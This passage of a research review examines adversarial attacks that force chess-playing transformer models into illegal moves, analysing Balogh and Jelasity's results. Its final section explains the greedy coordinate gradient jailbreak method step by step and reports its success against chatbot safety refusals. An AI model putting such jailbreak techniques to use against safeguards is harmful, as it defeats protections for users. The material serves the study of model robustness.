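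Against the sampling models, the variant succeeded less often than the original on the two curated datasets. It succeeded in 67.0% of games for Stockfish-8M, compared with 78.7% for the original, and in 56.1% for Lichess-16M, compared with 65.4%. For Random-10M it did slightly better than the original, with 97.9% compared with 95.8%.

Under greedy decoding, the variant raised the success rate against Random-10M from 97.2% to 99.4%. It succeeded in 64.4% of games against Stockfish-8M and 48.1% against Lichess-16M. Balogh and Jelasity call the general improvement marginal, but it is nine or ten percentage points for the Lichess model, more than four standard errors. The original attack did better against the Random-10M model trained with the legal-distribution objective, succeeding in 99.2% of games compared with 96.7% for the variant.

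Balogh and Jelasity suspect a mismatch between an attack that scores whole moves and a model that decodes one token at a time. If the model sampled from its full distribution, the summed probability of all illegal moves would equal the chance of an illegal reply. But top-k sampling keeps only the four most likely tokens, first for the starting square and then for the destination, and rescales their probabilities each time. The sum may therefore be a poor estimate of the actual chance.

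This does not explain why the variant improves on the original under greedy decoding. Perhaps a large total means the model is no longer tracking the position accurately, which would make errors more likely on later turns even if the next reply is legal. In the worked position, C does not cause an immediate error, but it leaves the model in a worse state than B would have if the model had answered B legally. Nobody has tested this explanation.

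### A model left to play both sides

Balogh and Jelasity write that the Illegal Move Oracle is always the strongest adversary, usually by a wide margin. Their results support this for the five adversaries under greedy decoding, but the Lichess-16M model failed more often when it continued games alone (42.7%) than against the Illegal Move Oracle (about 39%).

Self-play appears to produce illegal moves more often than the strongest adversary does. The four-point gap is slightly under two standard errors, assuming the two sets of games are independent, so chance could explain it. For the Lichess model trained with a joint probe, the two rates are practically equal, at about 35%. Even a tie would be surprising, though, because the adversary examines the probabilities of illegal replies to every possible move, while self-play involves no attempt to cause them.

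The two methods probably don't count the same errors. Under the Illegal Move Oracle, White always plays legally, so only an illegal reply by Black can count. In the self-played games, the model also makes White's moves, and Balogh and Jelasity describe the game as continuing until the model fails, with no exception for White. The natural reading is that errors by either side count, though they don't say so explicitly.

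The failure rates also suggest this. When White followed the model's preferences but was restricted to legal moves, only Black's errors counted, and the Lichess model failed in 28.7% of games. Without that restriction, it failed in 42.7%. Removing the restriction raised the rate from 17.2% to 26.3% for Random-10M and from 19.0% to 31.6% for Stockfish-8M. If each side of the Lichess model had an independent 28.7% chance of failing, at least one would fail in 1 − 0.713² ≈ 49% of games. The actual rate of 42.7% is lower, which is unsurprising when the first error by either side ends the game, but it is much closer to 49% than to 28.7%.

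When only Black's errors count, 28.7% is the better baseline. The Illegal Move Oracle beats it by about ten points, so it is still the strongest of the five. However, another method in the study, the summed variant, reached 48.1% against the same model, well above both the Illegal Move Oracle and the self-played games.

Balogh and Jelasity don't count self-play as an adversary, since no player chooses moves to make the model fail, and they note that it is generally among the weaker tests. This is clearly true for Random-10M, where the Illegal Move Oracle succeeds almost four times as often. Self-play is still a useful first test because it needs no scoring function and the rules program only has to check the finished game. The Random-10M chess model failed in 26.3% of self-play games even though it always played its top choice, compared with 11.5% for the Othello model of Cao and colleagues,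 even though that model sampled its moves without being restricted to likely ones. This is unsurprising, since chess has longer games and more complicated rules, but it means that results from Othello may give too favourable an impression of such models.

### What the attacks cost

The Illegal Move Oracle requires a lot of computation because it evaluates the model's possible replies to every legal move before playing one. With 30 legal moves, it has to process 30 different histories each turn and compute the probabilities of many two-token replies for each. Adversarial Detours and the baseline that follows the model's predictions need the model's probabilities only for the current position. Balogh and Jelasity put the computation for the Illegal Move Oracle at 10 to 20 times that of these single-inference attacks.

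They measured the costs on one Nvidia H100, a high-end data-centre chip, while the models used top-k sampling. Against Random-10M the average times per game were:

| Adversary | Seconds per game |
|---|---|
| Model's preferred moves | 0.9 |
| Random moves | 0.9 |
| Adversarial Detours | 1.5 |
| Board State Oracle | 15.9 |
| Illegal Move Oracle | 28.7 |

Against this model, the strongest attack takes 19 times as long as Adversarial Detours and 34 times as long as following the model's predictions, so the upper end of the stated range is a little low. A full set of 1,000 games takes about eight hours. Against the model trained on 500,000 random games, which breaks the rules much sooner, each game takes only 7.9 seconds. The Board State Oracle is slower, at 10.9 seconds, although Balogh and Jelasity say they could have made its code more efficient.

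These running times matter for the comparison because a tester could spend the same time repeating a faster attack. Random moves succeed in 67.3% of games against Random-10M. If repeated games from the same opening were independent, four of them would have a 1 − 0.327⁴, or about 99%, chance of producing at least one violation, and would take less than four seconds. Against Lichess-16M, where random moves succeed in only 10.7% of games, five games would give 1 − 0.893⁵, or about 43%, under the same assumption. That is slightly higher than the success rate of one game with the Illegal Move Oracle. Some openings are probably harder to exploit than others, which would lower these figures, and the running times and success rates come from different decoding rules. Still, the calculation suggests that the Illegal Move Oracle may be the strongest attack per game but not per second. Balogh and Jelasity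 did not compare attacks with equal computing time.

The strength of the attack hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a model is sound, since even random moves exposed the Lichess model in about 107 of 1,000 games. It matters more when weak attacks find nothing or when the aim is to compare models. A tester who used only random moves would conclude that Lichess-16M is about six times as robust as Random-10M, because the attack success rates are 10.7% and 67.3%. With the Illegal Move Oracle, the ratio is about two and a half.

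### Looking further ahead

Balogh and Jelasity describe the Illegal Move Oracle as an explicit lookahead search. It looks ahead one move of its own and one reply. It can detect a move that is about to cause an error, but it assigns no value to a move that only sets up a later error.

The earlier example of the queen's check from h5 shows why preparation might matter. The queen can reach h5 only after e2e4 has opened its path, but e2e4 itself need not raise the probability of an illegal reply. An adversary that looks only one move ahead would therefore have no reason to prefer e2e4, and could find the sequence only by chance.

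Deeper search would be easier against these models than in ordinary chess, where an engine has to consider every reply its opponent might make. A model with greedy decoding has exactly one reply to each history, so the possibilities multiply only on White's turns. With 30 legal moves per turn, an adversary would have to examine 30 histories to look one turn ahead, 900 for two turns and 27,000 for three. If each history took as long to examine as it does now, looking three turns ahead would multiply the computing time by about 900, from half a minute to seven hours per game. A faster method would be to keep only the ten most promising histories at each stage, which would take about ten times as long as the present search.

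An adversary that planned ahead could also avoid lines that lead to an early checkmate or draw, which the present scores ignore. Balogh and Jelasity did not test any such search, so their success rates are lower bounds on what one could achieve. For the Lichess model under greedy decoding, the bound is at least 48.1%, the success rate of the summed variant, and probably higher, because different attacks may succeed from different openings. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) released all 48 GPT-2 and LLaMA models and 24 board-state probes in *chess-models*, so other researchers can try a deeper search on the same networks.

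## What changes the success rate: training data, objective, game length and error type

Balogh and Jelasity's 24 GPT-2 models have the same architecture and size, yet random moves defeat one of them in 7.5% of games and another in 99.8%. Most of the difference comes from the training games and objective. Some comes from how long the games last, which is a poor indicator of how well a model knows chess.

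### The six datasets

Three datasets consist of random legal moves and three are curated. Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves from all six.

| Dataset | Games | Average length in moves | Games that stop before the rules require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 500,000 | 97 | none |
| Random-2M | 2 million | 97 | none |
| Random-10M | 10 million | 97 | none |
| Millionbase-500k | 500,000 | 75 | 94% |
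| Stockfish-8M | 7.9 million | 81 | none |
| Lichess-16M | 16.2 million | 70 | 70% |

Millionbase is a collection of high-quality games. In Stockfish-8M, the engine Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength. The attacked model always plays Black, so a model trained on Stockfish-8M learned Black's moves from the engines that usually lose.

The 150-move limit probably excludes few human games, but it changes the random datasets a good deal. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) let 10,000 random games run to their end, which took 328 moves on average. Games in the random datasets average 97 moves, so these datasets contain only unusually short random games.

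### What the two objectives teach

The next-token objective rewards only the move that was played, whereas the legal-distribution objective sets a target probability for every token. For the first token of a move, the target is uniform over the squares that hold a movable piece. For the second, it is uniform over that piece's legal destinations. If a pawn promotes, the target for the third token is uniform over the four possible new pieces.

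After e2e4 e7e5, for example, White has 29 legal moves from 12 starting squares. Each of those squares gets a target of 1/12, and the other 52 squares get zero. The bishop on f1 has five destinations, so each bishop move has a target of 1/12 × 1/5 = 1/60. The king has only one move, e1e2, which gets the full 1/12.

| Piece | Legal moves | Target for its square | Target for each of its moves | Share of random games that move this piece next |
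|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of seven pawns | 2 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Knight on b1 | 2 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Knight on g1 | 3 | 8.3% | 2.8% | 10.3% |
| Queen on d1 | 4 | 8.3% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Bishop on f1 | 5 | 8.3% | 1.7% | 17.2% |
| King on e1 | 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 3.4% |

The objective is thus uniform over tokens at each step, not over whole moves. The last column gives the probabilities that a next-token model would approach if it were trained on unlimited random games, where all 29 moves are equally common.

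The legal-distribution objective also gives the model information that no game record contains. A rules program assigns a target of zero to every illegal token, so the model no longer learns from positive examples alone, as a learner does in Gold's setting. This matters most for curated data, where the next-token objective gives a model no way to distinguish a terrible move from an illegal one. But the positions still come from the training games. A model trained this way on Lichess games learns that moving a queen to an attacked square is legal, but it seldom trains on the kind of position that follows.

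Training the models jointly with a board-state probe had little effect on the success rates.

### More games, or more training

Larger datasets make the models harder to attack. These are the results for the next-token models trained on random games:

| | Random-500k | Random-2M | Random-10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of random moves | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| Success rate of the Illegal Move Oracle | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
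| Average length of games against the Illegal Move Oracle | 20.9 | 27.9 | 51.5 |

The Illegal Move Oracle wins nearly every game at all three sizes, so its success rate reflects little of the improvement, but the number of moves it needs more than doubles.

The success rate of random moves also falls as the curated datasets get larger, from 82.3% for Millionbase-500k to 14.9% for Stockfish-8M and 10.7% for Lichess-16M. But these datasets also differ in who played the games, so the random datasets are the better test of the effect of size.

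Even there, the amount of training changes along with the size of the dataset. Every model made three passes through its data in batches of 512 games, so the Random-500k model received about 2,900 weight updates and the Random-10M model about 59,000. Some of the improvement may come from the longer training rather than the greater variety of games. Training a model for longer on a small dataset would help to separate the two effects, but Balogh and Jelasity did not do this.

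### Why models trained on strong play look robust

The next-token Lichess-16M model resists the Illegal Move Oracle far better than Random-10M, but Balogh and Jelasity doubt that this reflects better knowledge of the rules. A model trained on good games predicts moves that are both good and legal, and they suggest that these moves bring the game back towards familiar positions, where the model rarely makes mistakes.

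The models' perplexities support part of this account. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. On unseen games of the kind each model was trained on, it is 2.2 for the Lichess model and 5.8 for Random-10M, so the Lichess model concentrates its predictions on far fewer moves.

To test the idea, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the usual warm-up with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves and ran 1,000 games for each length.

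| Adversary | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial Detours | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board State Oracle | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Model's preferred moves | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

Most of the Lichess model's apparent advantage disappears after a warm-up of 60 random moves. Its failure rate is then 86.4%, 11 points below that of Random-10M, whose ordinary warm-ups are also random but only 10 moves long.

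The random warm-ups are also longer than the familiar ones. Balogh and Jelasity did not run familiar warm-ups of 20, 40 or 60 moves, so it is impossible to tell from their figures how much of the rise comes from starting later in the game.

Walker and Lyons separated the two effects in a related task. They trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the whole position after every move, including castling rights and move counters, instead of predicting the next move. Their largest transformer output the entire position correctly after 99.96% of moves in human games and 97.38% of moves in random games cut to the same lengths. Unfamiliar play alone therefore raised the error rate about 65-fold, from 0.04% to 2.62%. Unseen tokens cannot explain the increase, because every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data.

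In full-length random games, the figure fell to 72.93%. These are errors in tracking the position, not illegal moves, but a network that loses track of the pieces is likely to make illegal moves too. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain a large part of the rise in the Lichess model's failure rate, and game length could add to it.

The proposed pull towards familiar positions is harder to confirm. It fits the results for the model's preferred moves well. When White also follows the model's predictions, 60 random moves raise the failure rate only from 28.7% to 35.1%, as expected if good moves by both sides return the game to familiar positions. But Balogh and Jelasity did not measure whether the later positions were more familiar. Strong play also shortens games, which leaves fewer chances to err. Both effects would make the model look robust even if it had not learned the rules any better.

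### The collapse after move 150

Many of the GPT-2 models become extremely unreliable as soon as a game exceeds 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. The effect is strongest in models trained on large datasets with the legal-distribution objective. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models do not use an abstract representation of the board that would work for games of any length.

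The collapse is weak evidence for that conclusion, because GPT-2 models would probably fail there whatever they knew about chess. A transformer needs some way to tell the order of its tokens, so GPT-2 learns one vector for each position in the sequence, called a position embedding, and adds it to the vector for the token at that position. A game of 150 moves takes about 300 tokens, and the vectors for later positions never affect a prediction during training, so training never adjusts them to be useful.

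Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, work out what happens to such a vector. Its gradient is exactly zero, so the only change comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step:

pⱼ ← (1 − ηλ)pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the vector for position j, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value. With weight decay at Balogh and Jelasity's settings, it would shrink by only about 13% even in the longest training run. The network therefore adds essentially random noise to every token from about move 151 onwards. Even a network that had tracked the board perfectly until then could lose track of it.

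Singh and colleagues showed the effect on a very simple task. They trained a one-layer transformer to copy the second-to-last token in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned position embeddings, it was always right at those lengths but only about 7% accurate on longer sequences, where guessing would give 5%.

The next experiment used rotary position embeddings, which later models such as LLaMA use. These rotate the vectors that the network compares when it decides which earlier tokens to use, by an angle that depends on each token's position. The positions n and t of two tokens then affect how well their vectors match only through the distance t − n, so a rule such as "use the token one place back" works at any length. Accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens, three times the longest training length. It fell gradually because the network spread its attention over more tokens.

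Untrained sequence positions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports an experiment that shifted training sequences by random amounts so that training covered every position used in the test. Accuracy on longer sequences improved greatly but remained imperfect.

The results from Balogh and Jelasity's 24 LLaMA models are consistent with this. These models can make legal moves beyond move 150, especially after training with the legal-distribution objective, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the rotary embeddings are the reason. This is plausible, although LLaMA also differs from GPT-2 in other ways. The LLaMA models still show a substantial bias towards the 150-move limit, possibly because no training game continues past that point, so a model can learn to predict that the game ends there.

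The LLaMA models use rotary embeddings but are still not sound. They break the rules more readily than the GPT-2 models overall. Most of their errors come before move 150, which is too early for untrained position vectors to be the cause. Among the LLaMA models trained with the legal-distribution objective, the Illegal Move Oracle defeated the Random-10M version in all 1,000 games and the Lichess-16M version in 99.6%.

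Walker and Lyons's transformer also has rotary embeddings, and its accuracy on random games falls over several hundred moves. It gets the full position right 99.99% of the time in the first 20 moves, about 80% around move 170, 38% around move 330 and almost never around move 410. Some of these errors are only in the move counters, which seldom affect whether a move is legal.

### Higher success rates but longer games

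Attacks succeed more often against most models trained on the legal-distribution objective (LD) than against their next-token (NT) counterparts, but the games last longer. Game lengths in the table exclude the 10-move warm-up.

| Training data | Adversary | Success, NT | Success, LD | Length, NT | Length, LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-10M | Illegal Move Oracle | 97.2% | 99.2% | 51.5 | 81.4 |
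| Random-10M | Random moves | 67.3% | 87.4% | 106.5 | 131.3 |
| Random-10M | Model's preferred moves | 17.2% | 90.0% | 46.7 | 125.5 |
| Stockfish-8M | Random moves | 14.9% | 91.3% | 51.8 | 129.1 |
| Lichess-16M | Random moves | 10.7% | 91.4% | 50.4 | 131.7 |

Balogh and Jelasity treat the longer games, in some cases nearly three times as long, as a sign that the legal-distribution objective teaches the rules better. However, the average lengths include games that ended normally. The next-token Lichess model's games against random moves are short mainly because nearly 90% of them end under the rules. Legal-distribution training does not favor checkmate over any other legal move, so the resulting model's games last longer. In these cases, a longer game may only mean that the model plays worse chess.

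Game length is a better measure of resistance when almost every game ends in a violation, as happens when the Illegal Move Oracle attacks models trained on random games. Under this attack, the legal-distribution objective lengthens the average game from 51.5 to 81.4 moves with 10 million training games and from 27.9 to 34.6 with 2 million. With 500,000, it shortens the average game slightly, from 20.9 to 18.7 moves. The objective seems to help, but by much less than a factor of three, and only with enough training data.

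The longer games also explain how the success rate can rise at the same time. These games average 131 moves, or 141 with the warm-up, so a large share of them must have reached the 150-move limit. A GPT-2 model that plays legally for 150 moves and then errs counts as a failure, just like one that errs on move 12.

### Failures missing from the breakdown

Balogh and Jelasity divide each success rate into illegal moves and false predictions that the game has ended, which they present as the two possible sources of success. The two parts often do not add up to the total. For the legal-distribution Random-10M model against random moves, illegal moves account for 6.2% and false endings for 5.6%. Together they make 11.8%, but the reported total is 87.4%, so the breakdown leaves out about 756 of the 1,000 games.

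Balogh and Jelasity do not mention the discrepancy or say how the breakdown treats errors after move 150. Their other figures suggest that these errors account for most of the gap, because it grows steadily with the length of the games:

| Model and adversary | Average length | Total success | Sum of the two parts | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k NT, Illegal Move Oracle | 20.9 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
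| Random-10M NT, Illegal Move Oracle | 51.5 | 97.2% | 94.7% | 2.5 |
| Random-10M LD, Illegal Move Oracle | 81.4 | 99.2% | 83.8% | 15.4 |
| Random-10M NT, Adversarial Detours | 96.7 | 51.6% | 29.3% | 22.3 |
| Random-10M NT, random moves | 106.5 | 67.3% | 25.7% | 41.6 |
| Random-10M LD, Adversarial Detours | 124.3 | 90.2% | 31.6% | 58.6 |
| Random-10M LD, random moves | 131.3 | 87.4% | 11.8% | 75.6 |

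The average lengths allow a rough check. If the missing 75.6% of games in the last row all failed just after the limit, about 142 moves after the warm-up, the remaining games would need to average (131.3 − 0.756 × 142)/0.244, or about 98 moves, to produce the overall average of 131.3. That length is plausible. If the missing failures had happened much earlier, the overall average could hardly be so high.

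This evidence is only indirect. Outputs that are not moves at all might also fall outside both categories, and a collapsing model may well produce many of them. Balogh and Jelasity have released the models, so anyone could settle the matter by repeating the games and recording when each violation occurs.

### What kinds of errors the models make

Balogh and Jelasity sort the violations into seven types:

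| Type | What the model outputs |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent piece | A move from an empty square |
| Opponent's piece | A move of a piece belonging to the other side |
| Immovable piece | A move of its own piece when that piece has no legal move |
| Invalid direction | A move in a direction the piece cannot go, such as a rook moving diagonally |
| Erroneous move | Some other illegal move, such as jumping over a piece or castling wrongly |
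| Structural error | Something that is not a move, such as e8q |
| Incorrect end prediction | The end-of-game marker while the game is still going on |

Immovable pieces and erroneous moves are among the most common error types for every model. The first type includes many failures to deal with a check. The reply b8c6 to the queen's check from h5 in the earlier example would count as this type.

Only the first two types clearly show that the model represents the position incorrectly. Models seem to learn early to move only their own pieces, since *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that one model learned this at the start of training. An immovable-piece error is more ambiguous, because the model may not know that it must answer a check, or it may have the queen on the wrong square and fail to detect the check. The Illegal Move Oracle provokes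 immovable-piece, invalid-direction and erroneous-move errors more often than the other attacks do. Balogh and Jelasity connect these types with knowledge of the rules, though all three are ambiguous in the same way.

The piece involved in an error depends on how the model was trained. Most immovable-piece, invalid-direction and erroneous-move errors involve the king in models trained on random games or with the legal-distribution objective, but pawns in next-token models trained on the large curated datasets. Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the difference. Kings may lead to errors because every reply to a check depends on them, and pawns because they have more special rules than any other piece.

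Evidence from other models supports the idea that check is difficult, at least in unfamiliar positions. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested a model of human play without an adversary. In random games, the model's first choice was legal 99.9% of the time overall but 96.6% when in check. In human games, it was legal 100.0% of the time, to one decimal place, even in check. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found a similar pattern in general-purpose language models. On boards with randomly placed pieces, positions in check made up 54% of the test but accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves, depending on the model.

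### False game endings

A model can break the rules by declaring an unfinished game over (a false ending) as well as by making an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity write that illegal moves cause the vast majority of successful attacks in almost all cases, but their figures do not support this for the next-token models trained on the two larger random datasets. Against the Random-10M model, false endings account for 50.2 points of the Illegal Move Oracle's 97.2% success rate, and illegal moves for 44.5. Adversarial Detours is the only attack that causes more illegal moves than false endings in that model.

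The human habit of resigning seems to affect the next-token Lichess model. When White plays the model's preferred moves, false endings account for 21.2 percentage points of the 28.7% failure rate and illegal moves for only 3.0. Resignation may also explain why this rate fell to 20.3% after 20 random moves, since such positions look less like those in which people resign.

But resignations cannot explain the false endings of Random-10M, because none of its training games stop early. Removing resignations also does not guarantee that a model will predict the end of a game correctly. Balogh and Jelasity tested this on 11,000 unseen games that ended in checkmate or stalemate. A model passed if it predicted the end after the final move and nowhere earlier. With next-token training, Random-10M passed in 68.1% of games, Lichess-16M in 31.2% and Stockfish-8M in 25.1%, although the Stockfish games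 all end under the rules. The legal-distribution objective, which allows the end marker only when the game is over, raised the Lichess figure to 61.4%.

A tester who cares mainly about how the pieces move could forbid the end marker and see what the model plays instead. The model would probably replace some false endings with legal moves, so the success rates would fall, most of all for the next-token models trained on random games.

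### Which comparisons the success rate supports

The final success rate is most useful for comparing models that have the same architecture and objective, were trained on the same kind of game, and face the same adversary. The improvement from Random-500k to Random-10M meets these conditions and is far too large to be sampling error. But Balogh and Jelasity trained one model for each combination, so a gap of a few points might come from the random starting weights.

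Comparing Lichess-16M with Random-10M is fair only for games that begin from familiar positions. The Lichess model fails less often in those games, but the random warm-ups show that little of this advantage carries over to other positions.

The final rate doesn't reliably show which objective is better. Against random moves, it is 91.4% for the legal-distribution Lichess model and 10.7% for the next-token one. But counting only the failures in Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, and dividing them by the number of replies, gives about one violation per 390 replies for the legal-distribution model and one per 345 for the next-token model. For Random-10M, the legal-distribution objective has a clear advantage, with one violation per 560 replies compared with one per 210. However, it does worse when White plays the model's preferred moves against Stockfish-8M, with one violation per 140 replies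 compared with one per 200.

These rates assume that the missing failures happened after move 150. If they happened earlier, the legal-distribution Lichess model would have one violation per 72 replies and the next-token model one per 236, which would reverse the ranking. Reporting the share of games with a violation by move 140 and the share still in progress then would avoid the problem.

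## Gradient-guided and reinforcement-learning attacks

All the attacks on chess models described so far choose one move at a time and consider only the model's next reply. A gradient-guided attack could change moves anywhere in the game history, using the network's weights to estimate which changes would make an illegal reply more likely. A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second network to play against the model, and this network could learn to set up an error many moves ahead.

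No published study appears to have used gradient-guided or reinforcement-learning attacks to force a game-playing sequence model to make an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity calculate gradients, but only to compare two parts of their networks. Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether altering an Othello network's activations can push it towards an illegal move. The evidence on how well these attacks work comes from language models, Go programs and simulated football, so it applies only indirectly to chess and Othello models.

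### How greedy coordinate gradient works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known gradient-guided attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Its original purpose was to make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. The attacker adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps changing those tokens until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase. An attacker could use the same procedure on a game model, changing moves in the history until the model is likely to answer with a chosen illegal move.

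The attacker needs a number that measures progress. If x is the input and y the target reply, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(y|x).

The loss falls as the target becomes more likely. It is 4.6 when the target has a probability of 0.01 and 0.7 when the probability is 0.5.

A gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in the input, but tokens can't change by tiny amounts, since there is no token between e4 and e5. *ADAPT* (2026) explains how GCG gets around this. The network normally looks up each token's vector in a table. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else, gives the same result and, unlike a lookup, has a gradient. For each input position i, the gradient gᵢ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing the current token a with another token b should change the loss by roughly gᵢ[b] − gᵢ[a].

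Each round of the attack has five steps.

1. Calculate the gradient at every position that the attacker may change. This takes one backward pass through the network.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative numbers.
3. Create a batch of candidates, each of which changes one randomly chosen position to a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the network on every candidate to find its actual loss.
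5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

Suppose an attacker starts with the history e2e4 f7f6 d1h5 from the earlier example and wants the model to reply b8c6, but can change only the queen's destination. From d1, the queen can reach e2, f3, g4 or h5. The numbers below are invented.

| Queen's destination | Number in the gradient | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
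|---|---|---|---|
| h5 (current) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| g4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| f3 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| e2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

With a shortlist of two, the attacker tests f3 and g4 and keeps g4, although f3 ranked higher by gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that the gradient is used only to find candidates, and the attacker chooses between them by their actual loss.

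Small details of the procedure matter a lot. An older method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG mainly in picking a single position in advance and testing replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to force exact phrases from the language model Vicuna, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. Two other gradient-based methods never succeeded.

### Why edited games need checking

The queen example contains a mistake that would ruin the attack. The target reply, b8c6, is illegal only because the queen on h5 gives check. With the queen on g4 there is no check, so GCG has lowered the loss by making b8c6 legal, and a model that plays it has followed the rules.

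This can't happen with a chatbot, where the attacker wants the same phrase whatever the added tokens are. In a game, the set of illegal replies depends on the history, so the attacker has to recalculate W(s) after every edit. The gradient cannot anticipate the change, because W comes from the rules program and not from the network. Naming one illegal move as the target is also needlessly strict when any illegal move would do. A more suitable loss for greedy decoding would be

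L(s) = log max M(b|s) over b ∈ W(s) − log max M(b|s) over b ∉ W(s).

It compares the most likely legal reply with the most likely illegal one, and a negative value means the model's most probable move is illegal. The Illegal Move Oracle's score does not compare these replies.

An edit can also make the history invalid. In the legal opening e2e4 d7d5 e4d5, White's pawn captures on d5. Changing the first move to e2e3 leaves e4 empty, so the third move is impossible and no reply to the history can count as a rule violation.

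Most single-token edits fail even sooner. Balogh and Jelasity's vocabulary has 71 tokens (64 squares, four letters for promotions and three markers), so an attacker has 140 ways to change one token of the opening move e2e4. Only one, e2e3, gives a legal move. Changing the starting square never gives a legal move, because no other piece can reach e4 on the first move. A chess attacker would do better to replace whole moves and estimate the effect of each replacement by adding the estimates for its two tokens.

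In Othello, each move is one token, but players never use a square twice, so a replacement must be a square that does not appear elsewhere in the history. After 50 moves, only ten squares qualify, and every later move must still trap at least one disc after the change. In a complete game of 60 moves, no single replacement can be valid because every playable square already appears.

The attacker can fix this by replaying each edited history in the rules program and discarding it if any move is illegal. This takes very little compute compared with running the network, so the attacker should do it first. It is harder to predict how many candidates would pass. Edits near the end of a history leave fewer later moves that could become illegal, but they also resemble what search attacks already do.

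An attacker must also decide whose moves to edit. Soundness covers every valid history, so a history in which the attacker chose both players' moves still counts as a counterexample. However, it does not show that the error could arise in a game against the model, which might have replied differently. If the model must choose Black's moves, changing an early White move may change every later reply, so the attacker has to replay the game from that point. The gradient for the old history is then of little use for the new one.

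Altering the activations directly, as Cao and colleagues suggest for Othello, would avoid these difficulties and could show which internal patterns lead to illegal moves. However, it would not refute soundness unless some valid history also produced the altered activations.

### Where a gradient could save time

GCG was designed for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, where testing every replacement is impractical. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses a typical shortlist of 256 tokens per position. With a vocabulary of 71, that shortlist would contain every token and the gradient would have no effect. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes an extreme case with a two-token vocabulary, where the gradient has an effect only if the shortlist contains one token.

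A chess attacker could use estimates to shortlist moves, but this gains little when choosing a single move. About 30 moves are legal on a typical turn, and the Illegal Move Oracle already tests all of them exactly. Shortlisting would save some computing time but could discard the best move.

Gradients are more useful when the attacker may change many moves at once. Suppose a history contains 20 White moves, each with 29 legal alternatives. There are 580 ways to change one move, few enough to test exhaustively, but about 160,000 ways to change two and roughly 3 × 10²⁹ combinations overall. One backward pass estimates the effect of each of the 580 single changes, and adding these estimates gives a rough ranking of the pairs.

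It is unclear how good the ranking would be. Adding two estimates assumes that the changes work independently, but chess moves often work only in combination, as e2e4 and d1h5 do. Even for a single change, the estimate extrapolates from a tiny adjustment to a complete replacement, which may put a different piece on a different part of the board.

A useful comparison would be the same attack without the gradient. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) describes greedy random search, a method for language models that picks a position, tries a batch of random replacements there and keeps the best. If a chess version restricted to valid histories found as many illegal replies as GCG in the same time, the gradient would not be helping.

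### What recent tests on language models suggest

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much compute attacks on language models use and how often they succeed. Each GCG step in their experiments required one backward pass and 128 forward passes. They compared GCG with two attacks that use no gradients. In one, another language model rewrites the request, and the other applies ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps.

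The table shows the results for three sizes of the model Qwen2.5. It gives the average computation needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Model size | GCG success | Template success | GCG cost | Template cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 20 | 8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 81% | 98% | 174 | 13 |
| 7 billion parameters | 73% | 94% | 400 | 23 |

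The gradient attack was never more efficient than the templates, and its disadvantage grew with model size. The ten-step limit probably counts against GCG, which improves its input gradually. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, allowed 200 steps and also found lower success rates against larger models: 62.6% with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% with one billion and 4.0% with 20 billion. But their three models came from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

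Balogh and Jelasity's chess models have 86 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the smallest of these. If the trend holds at smaller sizes, they should be easy targets for GCG. But the language-model attacks could use any string of tokens, while attacks on the chess models must use valid games, which may cancel out the advantage.

Chess would at least make scoring unambiguous, because a rules program can check whether a move is legal. Tan and colleagues' success rate depended on how they scored answers. For the smallest model, it was 93.3% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase, 31 points higher than when another language model judged whether the answer was harmful.

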